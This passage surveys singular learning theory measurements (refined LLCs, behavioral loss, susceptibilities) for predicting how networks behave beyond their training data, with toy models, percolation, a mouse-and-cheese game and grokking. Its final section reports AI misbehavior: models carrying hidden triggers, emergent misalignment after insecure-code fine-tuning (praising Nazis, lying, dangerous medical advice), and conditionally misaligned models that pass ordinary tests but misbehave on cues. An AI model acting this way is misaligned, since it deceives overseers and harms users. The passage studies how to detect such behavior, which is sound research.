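Suppose two programs both correctly handle two equally common training inputs. In the first program, entry 1 matters only for the first input and entry 2 only for the second, with one possible error each. The averages of g₁² and g₂² are both 1/2, and the average of g₁g₂ is 0. In the second program, both entries matter for both inputs, so all three averages are 1. The first program's matrix has no flat direction, but the second's has one, because opposite changes to the two entries cancel. A Bayesian learner can therefore assign one program a higher probability than the other even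 though their predictions are identical.

If an entry matters only for inputs that never occur in training, its g_i is zero on every training input. By the same formula, its row and column in the matrix are then zero, so the training loss does not constrain the entry at second order. The entry may still affect the loss at higher order, because an error elsewhere in the code could make the machine use it on a training input.

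A small linear model shows both possibilities. Its output is y = ax₁ + bx₂, and its loss is half the mean squared error. The correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but in training x₁ is a standard normal variable and x₂ is always zero. Training sets a to its correct value of 1. The gradient for b is always zero, so b stays at its starting value, say 0, although its correct value is also 1.

The excess training loss is ½(a − 1)², so the exact learning coefficient is 1/2. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate is 30/(2 × 230), or about 0.065. Neither number depends on b, so in this model we can't determine from the training loss alone whether b is right.

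Now suppose x₂ reaches the output through a hidden unit that could also carry x₁. The unit computes h = cx₁ + x₂, the output is ax₁ + bh, and training has set c to 0. A small change in c would make the output on the training data depend on b. The curvature of the training loss becomes 1 + b², so the estimate is about 0.065 if b = 0 and 0.115 if b = 1. The exact coefficient is still 1/2 in both cases.

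The training estimate therefore contains some information about a weight that has no effect on the trained network's outputs on the training data, but it does not show which value of that weight is correct. Here the lower estimate belongs to the wrong network, but it would belong to the right one if the correct rule were y = x₁.

### A refined LLC with the correct answers

The most direct extension is to estimate the LLC on deployment data. Return to the original two-weight model, and suppose that in deployment x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. If we know the correct answers, the deployment loss is

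L′ = ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²

At the trained weights w*, where a = 1 and b = 0, this loss is 1/2. Any small increase in b lowers it, so w* is not a minimum on the deployment data, although the refined LLC requires it to be one.

The estimator still returns a number, but it is about −3.5 instead of the 0.13 it would be if b were correct. The deployment loss pulls b towards 1 and the localization term pulls it back towards 0, so the sampled values average 30/230, or about 0.13. This lowers the average of ½(b − 1)² from 0.5 to 0.380, which contributes 30 × (0.380 − 0.5), or about −3.6, to the estimate. The contribution from a is 0.065.

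A negative estimate shows clearly that something is wrong, but smaller errors are harder to notice. If b is wrong by e, the estimate is

0.130 − 3.66e²

An error of 0.134 therefore gives 0.065, the same value we would get if x₂ had no effect in deployment. Because two effects have canceled, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the new inputs make no difference.

This problem is likely to arise in practice because training minimizes the loss on q, not q′. The farther the deployment data is from the training data, the more likely some change to the weights would improve performance on the deployment data.

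### Behavioral loss

We can avoid this problem by measuring how far the outputs move from those of the trained network, instead of how wrong they are. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the behavioral loss for this purpose. If f_w(x) is the output at weights w, a version that matches the loss in the example is

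L_B(w) = average over inputs of ½‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²

Bushnaq and colleagues omit the factor of ½ and average over the training data. For language models, they suggest the KL divergence instead of the squared difference. Ji and colleagues used a loss of this kind to study Pythia-1B. This loss is similar to the method that used a one-layer model's predictions as targets, except that the targets are now the network's own predictions.

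The behavioral loss is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is always a minimum, even if training stopped early. It also detects changes that the training loss can miss. Suppose a model with one weight θ outputs cos θ on one example and sin θ on another, and the correct answer to both is 0. Its average loss is 1/4 for every θ, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The ordinary learning coefficient is therefore 0, even though changing θ changes both outputs. With the behavioral loss, the coefficient is 1/2.

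If the network fits its training data exactly, the behavioral loss gives a coefficient at least as high as the training loss does. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this always holds, but it can fail when the fit isn't exact. Suppose the output is 1 + w² and the correct answer is 0. The excess training loss near w = 0 is approximately w², so λ = 1/2. The behavioral loss is ½w⁴, so λ = 1/4. A small change in w raises the training loss more than the behavioral loss because the output was already wrong and the change makes it worse.

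Nothing in the definition requires training inputs, so we can extend the behavioral loss to deployment inputs. In the two-weight model it is then

L_B = ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 0)²

Each weight contributes 0.065, so the estimate is 0.13, twice the value on training inputs. The exact coefficient also doubles, from 1/2 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice the coefficient of the behavioral loss at a chosen loss scale. At a very small scale, this count is 1 on the training inputs and 2 on the deployment inputs.

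The comparison requires no correct answers to detect a weight that has no effect in training but can affect deployment. The weight-refined estimate for b alone is 0 on training inputs and 0.065 on deployment inputs, which shows that b is this weight.

But the result is the same for every value of b, right or wrong, and doesn't even show that the network uses x₂. In the example b = 0, so x₂ doesn't affect the trained network's output, and ablating b would change nothing. The estimate is still 0.13 because changing b would make x₂ affect the output. Behavioral loss therefore measures how sensitive the deployment outputs are to changes in the weights, rather than what the existing weights do.

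### The deployment loss as an observable

The remaining approach is to sample weights using only the training loss and record the deployment loss at each sample. In susceptibility terms, the deployment loss is the observable φ, and the data shift is from the training to the deployment distribution. Influence functions and the reward model experiment also use losses on chosen examples as observables.

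The samples come from the training posterior, so the deployment loss does not need a minimum at w*. In the two-weight model, a has the same effect in training and deployment, so the two losses differ by ΔL = ½(b − 1)². Only b contributes to the covariance, and if it is wrong by e,

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) = −(e²/γ + 1/(2γ²))

With γ = 200, χ is about −0.0050 if b is wrong by 1 and −0.0000125 if b is right. The negative sign means that adding deployment data, with its correct answers, would lower the deployment loss.

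The formula contains γ but not nβ. The training loss does not constrain b, so the localization term alone determines the spread of the samples of b, which have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. Doubling γ halves χ for the wrong network and quarters it for the right one, so the size of χ depends largely on the experimenter's choice of γ.

It is also a poor guide to what retraining would do. Multiplying χ by nβ gives −0.15, the initial rate at which the average deployment loss changes as we mix in deployment data. At that rate, a mixture with 10% deployment data would lower the loss by about 0.015. But if we trained on the mixture for long enough, b would reach 1 and the loss would fall by the full 0.5, because changing b doesn't raise the loss on the original training data.

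The table compares the three measurements with the training estimate and with the deployment loss itself.

| Measurement | b wrong by 1 | b right | Needs correct deployment answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate on training data | 0.065 | 0.065 | No |
| Refined LLC on deployment data | −3.5 | 0.13 | Yes |
| LLC of the behavioral loss on deployment inputs | 0.13 | 0.13 | No |
| Susceptibility of the deployment loss | −0.0050 | −0.0000125 | Yes |
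| Deployment loss at w* | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

### Adding only a little deployment data

When w* may not be a minimum on the probe distribution, the usual remedy is to mix a limited amount of probe data into the training data. Baker and colleagues used mixtures of 10% probe data and 90% training data (δh = 0.1).

This works for weights that the training data constrains. Suppose deployment required a to be 2 instead of 1. The best value of a would be 1 away from its trained value on pure deployment data, but only 0.1 away on the mixture, because nine tenths of the mixture would still favor a = 1.

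The remedy fails for the weights that the training data leaves open, such as b. The training loss does not depend on b, so the mixture's loss in that direction is 0.1 × ½(b − 1)², which is lowest at b = 1. Reducing the share of deployment data, even to 0.1%, makes the slope gentler but does not move the minimum closer to w*.

In this example it also hides the failure. At δh = 0.1, the refined LLC estimate is 0.029 if b is wrong by 1 and 0.073 if b is right. The estimate of −3.5 is gone, and the wrong network now only appears simpler than it did on the training data. An experimenter who saw only 0.029 would have no obvious reason to reject it.

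The mixture also divides the susceptibility by ten, so χ for the wrong network becomes −0.00050. Dividing by δh restores the original size but may not restore the precision. Baker and colleagues estimated the mixture's loss from batches of 64 texts, of which about six came from the probe dataset, and the noise from the other texts does not shrink in proportion to the susceptibility.

There is little reason to accept these drawbacks when the observable is a loss on deployment data and the samples come from the training posterior, because the covariance formula is valid for pure q′ whether or not w* is a minimum of the loss on q′. The mixture also cannot fix a linear prediction that fails because very little data can move b a long way.

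### When the loss already shows the error

If the correct deployment answers are available, the simplest test is to compute the deployment loss, which requires no sampling. In the example, this loss is 0.5 if b is wrong and 0 if b is right. The susceptibility doesn't help detect this error any better, because apart from a tiny constant it equals the deployment loss multiplied by −2/γ.

But the loss does not show whether the training data caused the error or merely allowed it. Suppose the correct deployment rule were y = 2x₁ instead of y = x₁ + x₂. The trained network would again have a deployment loss of 0.5, but correcting the error would require changing a, which would make the network worse on its training data. A developer would have to choose between the two rules or find an input that indicates which one applies. A little extra data can correct the error in b without making the network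 worse on its original training data.

Susceptibilities can distinguish these cases in principle, because the training posterior allows b to vary more than a. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, χ differs only slightly, at −0.0050 for the error in b and −0.0044 for the error in a. At nβ = 3,000, the values would be −0.0050 and about −0.0003. The localization at the settings used for language models would hide most of this useful information.

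Measurements on single components could also help locate the source of an error. A loss describes the whole network, while a behavioral LLC for b alone shows that this weight is newly relevant in deployment. Ablation and ordinary gradients can provide similar information with less compute, so an experiment would need to show that the new measurements add information those methods don't provide.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the broader objection that practical testing may be enough, since machine learning has advanced this far without a theory of how structure affects generalization. They compare AI to steam engines, which engineers first developed largely by trial and error. As engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and a theory of thermodynamics became necessary for safety. The comparison makes it plausible that AI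 will need a theory too, but it gives no particular reason to think that learning coefficients will supply one.

### Inputs that nobody has collected

All three measurements require deployment inputs, and the most worrying inputs may be ones nobody has thought of. An experimenter who never considers moving the coin will not include a moved coin in the probe data. Once someone thinks of it, they can easily see what happens by running the agent.

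A broad sample of deployment data may not solve this problem. Suppose x₂ is zero in 99% of deployment inputs and a standard normal variable in the rest. The curvature in b is then 0.01, and the behavioral LLC estimate rises only from 0.065 to 0.066, which is too little to notice. The exact coefficient is still 1 because it describes arbitrarily small losses. A rare input that completely changes a network's behavior could be just as hard to detect.

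Bushnaq and colleagues propose choosing the loss scale deliberately instead of taking the mathematical limit. For example, researchers could ignore differences smaller than the variation between networks trained from different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of scale an open problem. For a rare but dangerous behavior, an average over all inputs is probably the wrong quantity at any scale, and a probe distribution of only suspicious inputs would be more sensitive.

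An algorithm could also find the relevant inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights into simple parts and tries to use as few of them as possible for each input. If removing a part doesn't change the network's output on certain inputs, that part is a degenerate direction for those inputs. The method therefore finds subsets of the data with their own degeneracies, whereas the data-refined LLC starts from a subset the experimenter has chosen. Attribution-based decomposition can uncover patterns the experimenter didn't expect, but only if they occur in the inputs it searches.

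Researchers could also look for directions that are flat on the training data without using any deployment data. This would correctly identify b as unconstrained in the two-weight model, but in a large network it would find a huge number of directions, many of them harmless, such as doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it. Researchers would need new inputs to tell these harmless directions from ones that are flat in training but affect behavior on other inputs.

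Because of this objection, researchers cannot use these methods to certify that a network will behave well on every input it might receive. The methods might still help them examine a known change, such as a new group of users or a new kind of document.

### Which goal the network has learned

Even with the right inputs, a single number may not show what a network has learned. In the two-weight model, the correct value of b is 1. A network with b = 0 does not use x₂, and one with b = 2 gives it twice the correct weight. Yet both have a deployment loss of 0.5, a refined LLC estimate of −3.5, a behavioral estimate of 0.13 and a susceptibility of −0.0050.

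A different observable distinguishes the two networks. Let φ be the network's output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which is b. Its susceptibility to the same data shift is 0.005 for the first network and −0.005 for the second, because the new data would raise b in the first and lower it in the second. Researchers could measure several such observables and compare the pattern of responses with the patterns of networks whose rules they already know.

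For the coin-collecting agent, one such observable might be the probability of moving left when the coin is on the left. Someone who chose it would already suspect that the agent had learned "move right", and could learn more from the probability itself than from its response. The response adds a prediction about how new training data would change that probability, but it does not identify a goal that nobody has proposed.

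The size of the learning coefficient does not identify the goal either. *Math for AI safety* stresses that nothing in the theory ensures that the solution it favors is the intended one rather than a shortcut that works only on the training distribution. The paper also leaves open whether a low coefficient favors mechanisms that people can understand. One proposed test uses small networks that add numbers modulo p, a task that trained networks often solve by combining waves of different frequencies. The test is whether each unit uses a single frequency in every exact solution with the lowest coefficient. A proof that this holds would link a low coefficient to a mechanism that researchers can read from the weights.

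Some critics doubt that anyone can understand large networks well enough for such comparisons to work, and prefer to rely on safeguards during deployment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large language models, though they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. The two approaches are also compatible, because a measurement that only identifies suspicious components or types of data could still help developers decide where to test more carefully or add safeguards.

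### The prediction problem

A stronger theory would predict how a network will behave outside its training distribution. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem and offers a simple version based on the coin game. In this version, the level is a line, and a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate an agent that always goes to the coin. The coin is at the right end in most training episodes and at a random position in a fraction ε of them.

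The question is how often, across random starting weights, the trained network follows "move right" when the coin is on the left. The answer should depend on ε, the width of the network and how the inputs encode the positions of the agent and the coin.

Mathematicians can already prove that the encoding, rather than the starting weights, determines which rule a linear policy follows. Standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same result under certain assumptions about convergence. In the two-weight regression model, however, b never changes from its starting value. This difference shows how much the prediction can depend on the details of the task and the loss.

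The coin problem would also be a good test for the three measurements. Researchers could train many networks with the coin always on the right, measure each one, and then move the coin. The measurements would have to be better than simpler properties, such as the starting weights or the outputs on a few probe states, at predicting which networks follow the coin. The mathematical problem is unsolved for every value of ε in networks of finite width, including those with only two hidden units.

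## Experiments away from the training distribution

No published experiment appears to have made that comparison. The closest work measures susceptibilities on physical data at different settings of a control parameter, and in a small game whose starting positions researchers can vary. In both cases, the new conditions are subsets or reweightings of the training data.

### Percolation at different densities

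*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies percolation, a simple model of how a fluid finds a way through a porous material. Each site of a 16-by-16 lattice is either occupied or empty. A state percolates if a connected cluster of occupied sites runs from the bottom row to the top. To generate data, the researchers occupy each site independently with probability h and keep only the states that percolate. The control parameter h therefore sets how densely the lattice is filled. If K(x) is the number of occupied sites in a state x, and N = 256 is the number of sites,

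q_h(x) ∝ h^K(x) · (1 − h)^(N − K(x)) if x percolates, and 0 otherwise

They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on a mixture of states, with h spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6. The network receives h as an input and predicts the sites one at a time, row by row from the bottom.

The data shift here is a small change in h instead of a mixture with a second dataset. Raising h gives more weight to states with more occupied sites, so the loss L^h rises if those states are harder to predict. With ℓ for the loss on one state,

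dL^h/dh = Cov_x(K, ℓ) / (h(1 − h))

This takes the place of ΔL in the covariance formula, which gives

χ(h) = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(K, ℓ)) / (h(1 − h))

The inner covariance is taken over states at fixed weights, and the outer one over sampled weights. The observable φ is the loss at the same value of h. For each h, the researchers sampled from the posterior for q_h rather than the posterior for the training mixture.

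Early in training, χ(h) was negative below about h = 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. The researchers conclude that the network fitted middle densities best. The curve flattened towards zero as the network learned to fit the whole range. Comparing the predicted and actual frequencies of occupied sites at each h would test this more directly.

Most sites have little to do with percolation, because the state could percolate whether or not they are occupied. The researchers therefore also measured the response from critical sites alone. A site is critical if, given the sites already revealed, it must be occupied for the state to percolate. For example, the last site in a row is critical if no earlier site in that row continues a cluster from the bottom. Restricting ℓ to critical sites gave a curve that was positive at every h and highest at low h throughout training.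 This led the researchers to predict that low-density states would teach the network about percolation fastest.

The researchers tested the prediction by retraining networks with more weight on low or high values of h. They gave each network the bottom eight rows of a state, had it generate the other eight, and recorded the height of the tallest cluster. Networks trained on more low-density states learned to continue clusters to the top sooner, and those trained on more high-density states learned to do so later.

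Simpler measurements partly reproduced the susceptibility results. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to be useful. The dot product between the gradient at each h and the gradient of the loss at critical sites ordered the values of h consistently, but it separated them less cleanly than the susceptibility did and changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate.

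Simple arithmetic also suggests the right direction. A network that used h but not percolation would assign a critical site probability h of being occupied. Its loss there would be −log h, which is 1.05 at h = 0.35 and 0.51 at h = 0.6. Learning percolation can therefore remove about twice as much loss per critical site in a low-density state. The retraining result is good evidence that the susceptibility was right, but weaker evidence that it was needed to predict the direction.

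All the measurements used values of h between 0.35 and 0.6, so each q_h was one slice of the training mixture. This made the estimates easier to justify, because the network had access to h and could fit each density separately. By the end of training, w* was therefore probably near a minimum for every slice. Measurements at densities outside this range, such as h = 0.2 or 0.8, would have tested whether the method still works on unfamiliar data.

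### Reweighting states by their collisions

Many datasets have no control parameter like h. The researchers' solution is to choose a quantity ψ(x) that they can calculate for each state, and to reweight the training data by it:

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(hψ(x))

Suppose ψ is 1 for half of the states and 0 for the rest. At h = 0.1, the states with ψ = 1 make up 52.5% of the data. The susceptibility at h = 0 again contains a covariance within a covariance, with ψ in place of K. As with extra probe datasets, extra choices of ψ add little compute. But reweighting can't produce a state that never occurs in q. For example, if the coin is always on the right in training, it will still be on the right for every choice of ψ.

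The researchers tried this on a simulated box of 64 round particles that fall under gravity and bounce off one another. They trained a transformer with about 433,000 weights to predict the particles' positions and velocities a short time later. They used the total force of all collisions as ψ and the excess loss from changes to the attention heads as the observable. The susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly turned negative just as the loss on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility for the whole network stayed flat.

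The loss on colliding particles already showed when the network learned to handle collisions. The susceptibility also showed that the attention heads were involved. This was predictable because only the attention heads carry information between particles in this architecture, so the experiment checks the susceptibility against a known answer.

### Replacing loss with regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, first released in January 2026, extends the learning coefficient to this setting by replacing the loss with the regret,

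G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where R(w) is the average total reward that the agent earns with weights w, and R_max is the highest average it could earn. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−nβG(w)) times the localization factor, and the LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in regret.

An agent's actions determine what data it collects, so the data distribution changes as its policy changes during training. In the theory, the estimate of the regret at w from an older episode is the episode's regret multiplied by the probability of its actions under w and divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. The probabilities that depend only on the environment cancel, so the estimate doesn't require them.

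The researchers prove that the free energy formula still holds, where n is now the number of episodes. They assume that no possible episode earns more than the best average reward from its starting point. This is true in deterministic environments if the network can represent an optimal policy, but false in many games of chance, where a lucky episode can earn more than the best average.

Regret also makes sampling harder in one respect. A language model's loss can grow without limit as the sampler moves away from w*, but regret cannot exceed that of an agent that earns no reward. A chain that moves too far may get stuck in a region of useless policies, where regret provides little information about how to return to w*.

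### The mouse and the cheese

The experiments use a game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse moves one square at a time and earns a reward only when it reaches the cheese. The reward shrinks by 2% for each step after the first, so a ten-step route earns 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers can calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

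In each training level, the cheese is on a random square with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.6, and training usually passed through three phases. The LLCs are averages over 25 training runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
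| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts for moves from simple, poor policies to complex, better ones. The regret curve alone would have been enough to find the transitions. The LLC estimate also showed that the network kept changing during phase 3, because it gradually declined although the policy barely changed.

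The researchers relate phase 2 to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that differs from the intended one but fits its training. If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have sought the corner rather than the cheese. But the goal was not ambiguous at α = 0.6, because the cheese could be anywhere in 60% of the levels. A mouse that always went to the corner therefore lost reward, which was visible in its regret on the training levels.

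The goal is ambiguous at α = 0, when the cheese is always in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues previously found that an agent trained this way still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The LLC estimates by phase come from agents trained at α = 0.6, so they do not show whether a measurement on corner levels could have predicted that failure.

The argument for measuring these agents on other distributions does not apply to the ambiguous case, α = 0. A policy that goes straight to the cheese is optimal for every α above zero, so its weights are near a minimum of the regret for any of those mixtures. An agent trained at α = 0 is near a minimum only for corner levels. On random levels, many small changes to its weights would improve it, the same problem that gave the two-weight model a negative estimate.

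### Differences that the policy does not show

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside a network playing the same game. For each of the 14,520 starting positions of mouse and cheese, they calculated how six parts of the network would respond if that position became more common. The parts were three blocks of convolutional layers, which process the grid as an image, two fully connected layers and the final layer, which chooses the action. The results formed a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each part.

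In phase 1, the mouse behaves the same way in every position, but the susceptibilities differ between positions. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network already had some latent understanding of the grid's geometry. The measurement alone doesn't show this, because the reward depends on where the mouse and cheese are even if the mouse's actions do not. The susceptibilities could therefore differ between positions even if the network had learned nothing about the positions.

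A more useful finding was that two small groups of positions had unusually large susceptibilities for places where the phase 1 policy earns no reward. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse starts on the left edge. In the other, the cheese is just below that corner and the mouse starts on the top row. Elliott and colleagues predicted that these positions help the agent reach phase 3, and tested this by removing them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions around the opposite corner.

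| Positions removed | Training runs | In phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| The two groups | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

This is strong evidence that the two groups matter for learning, and there is a simple explanation for why they do. A mouse that moves only up and left gets stuck in the corner, one step from the cheese, so a single accidental step right or down earns a reward. Calculating the positions where small changes to the policy affect reward the most might have identified the same groups without posterior sampling.

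The main claim about hidden structure concerns phase 3, when the mouse finds the cheese from every direction. At the start of that phase, the susceptibilities still formed two clusters. One contained positions with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, which the corner-seeking policy already handled, and the other contained the rest. Elliott and colleagues hypothesize that the network uses a simpler procedure, inherited from phase 2, for the first group and a more complex one for the second. They interpret positive susceptibilities as increases in complexity, but here, as with language models, the sign of χ need not match the change in a refined LLC.

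Similar clusters appeared when α was 1 and no direction was special in the data. In 79% of 101 runs, one or two of the four straight directions stood out, and which ones depended mostly on the starting weights. Adding more positions of one kind could affect which direction stood out. The direction with the mouse to the right of the cheese stood out alone in about 15% of ordinary runs, 60% of runs when such positions made up an extra 20% of the training levels, and 77% when they made up an extra 30%.

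Elliott and colleagues checked whether the clusters reflected a real difference in processing by using activation steering, which changes a network's activations while it runs.

1. Record a layer's activations for a given position of mouse and cheese.
2. Move the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and record the activations again.
3. Add a multiple of the difference to the original activations, and find the smallest multiple that stops the mouse from choosing a step towards the cheese.

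They predicted that the directions that stood out would be harder to disrupt. At the second fully connected layer, they were in 76% of 79 runs, and the required multiple was 0.076 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.054 to 0.098). In the first convolutional block, the difference was small and had the opposite sign. Steering uses neither the posterior nor the regret, so the agreement in later layers is good evidence that the susceptibilities detected something real that was not visible in the policy.

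But steering also revealed differences between directions that the susceptibilities missed. When α was 0.5, positions with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to disrupt, even in runs where the susceptibilities did not single them out. When α was 1, the clusters had almost disappeared by the end of training. Only 2 of 97 runs then met the criterion for a special direction, compared with 80 of 101 early in phase 3. Yet the directions that had stood out early were still harder to disrupt, by an average of 0.127. Researchers relying only on the susceptibilities might have wrongly concluded that the network had come to treat all directions alike.

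The evidence also went against the idea of a procedure inherited from phase 2. Some agents trained at α = 0.5 went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. If the difference between directions came from phase 2, it should have been smaller in those agents. Measured by steering at the end of training, it was larger, at 0.297 compared with 0.176. Agents that had passed through phase 2 ended with more distinct susceptibility clusters, but mainly because they had entered phase 3 later, which left less time for the clusters to fade.

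Steering alone could have revealed the difference between directions, but the susceptibilities gave a reason to compare them. Elliott and colleagues also tried patterning in this game by choosing starting positions that should change the clusters, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

Nearly all these measurements used the training distribution. Elliott and colleagues measured on uniformly random levels only for agents in phase 3, because earlier agents might not be near a minimum on those levels. The January paper, however, argues that such estimates also make sense in the intermediate phases. In either case, every position in the random levels had some chance of appearing in training.

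### Grokking and held-out examples

Some research on grokking, or delayed generalization, comes closer to what we want because it compares a measurement on training data with performance on examples held out of training. Cullen and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using some of the 2,809 possible pairs for training and the rest for validation. Over 100 runs, the LLC estimated on the training pairs rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy improved.

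They interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one. The measured curves support this better than their formulas do. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives λ = 80,896. The formula for memorization gives at most 27,136, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the memorization formula treats the first layer's weights as frozen and so counts fewer directions. The generalizing solution's coefficient would be lower than the typical value if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units.

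Two simpler measurements, which don't require sampling from a posterior, also detect the change. The trace of the Hessian closely followed the LLC until validation accuracy leveled off, then rose while the LLC kept falling. *Less is More* (2025) used local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions a network's activations vary in around a token. In small transformers that learned modular addition, its average over the training data rose at first and then dropped markedly in the runs that grokked.

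Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect the LLC to be informative here. For a Bayesian learner that can represent the true distribution q, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n. But the theorem only covers new examples drawn from q. The validation pairs are such examples because, although the network has not seen them, they come from the same table of sums and follow the same rule as the training pairs.

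Two networks can both pass the validation test and still disagree under a shifted distribution, as networks in the parentheses task did. In the two-weight model, holding out some training examples would not reveal whether b is right, because x₂ is zero in every training example. Grokking separates memorization from a rule that works on q, but goal misgeneralization requires a way to choose between rules that all work on q.

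### Language models under a shift

No published study appears to have used a refined LLC or a component susceptibility to predict how a language model will behave on data that differs from its training data, such as whether it has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only when a certain cue is present, or whether misbehavior will spread to other subjects after fine-tuning.

The closest work is probably *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which applies Bayesian influence functions to anomaly detection. In principle, if the loss on a new input hardly covaries with the losses on trusted examples, the model may be processing that input unusually. This could help detect a trigger when it arrives, but predicting a model's behavior before anyone has seen the trigger is harder.

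Emergent misalignment would make a good test case. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that this broader misbehavior appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early avoided the misbehavior and kept an average of 93% of the narrow-task performance.

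Researchers could measure refined LLCs and susceptibilities at a series of checkpoints around this point, and use them to predict which checkpoints will misbehave before asking the model any unrelated questions. The predictions would need to beat simple alternatives. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls, so the loss alone is a useful predictor. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to predict which prompts will be affected. The farther a prompt's activations are from the average for the fine-tuning data, the less fine-tuning affects the response.

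An even better experiment would compare models that have the same training loss but behave differently outside the training distribution. Such models may be hard to produce by varying the training schedule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried several schedules and found no clearly different solutions.

The models in *Conditional misalignment* may be more suitable. The paper examines three common remedies for misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable in its training context. Models treated this way can behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when the context contains certain cues. Researchers could compare them with models that never saw the harmful data, first on ordinary prompts and then on prompts with the cues. If the measurements separated the two groups on ordinary prompts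 alone, they would reveal a difference that ordinary testing had missed. Reading the models' answers might work just as well if the measurements separated the groups only when the cues were present.
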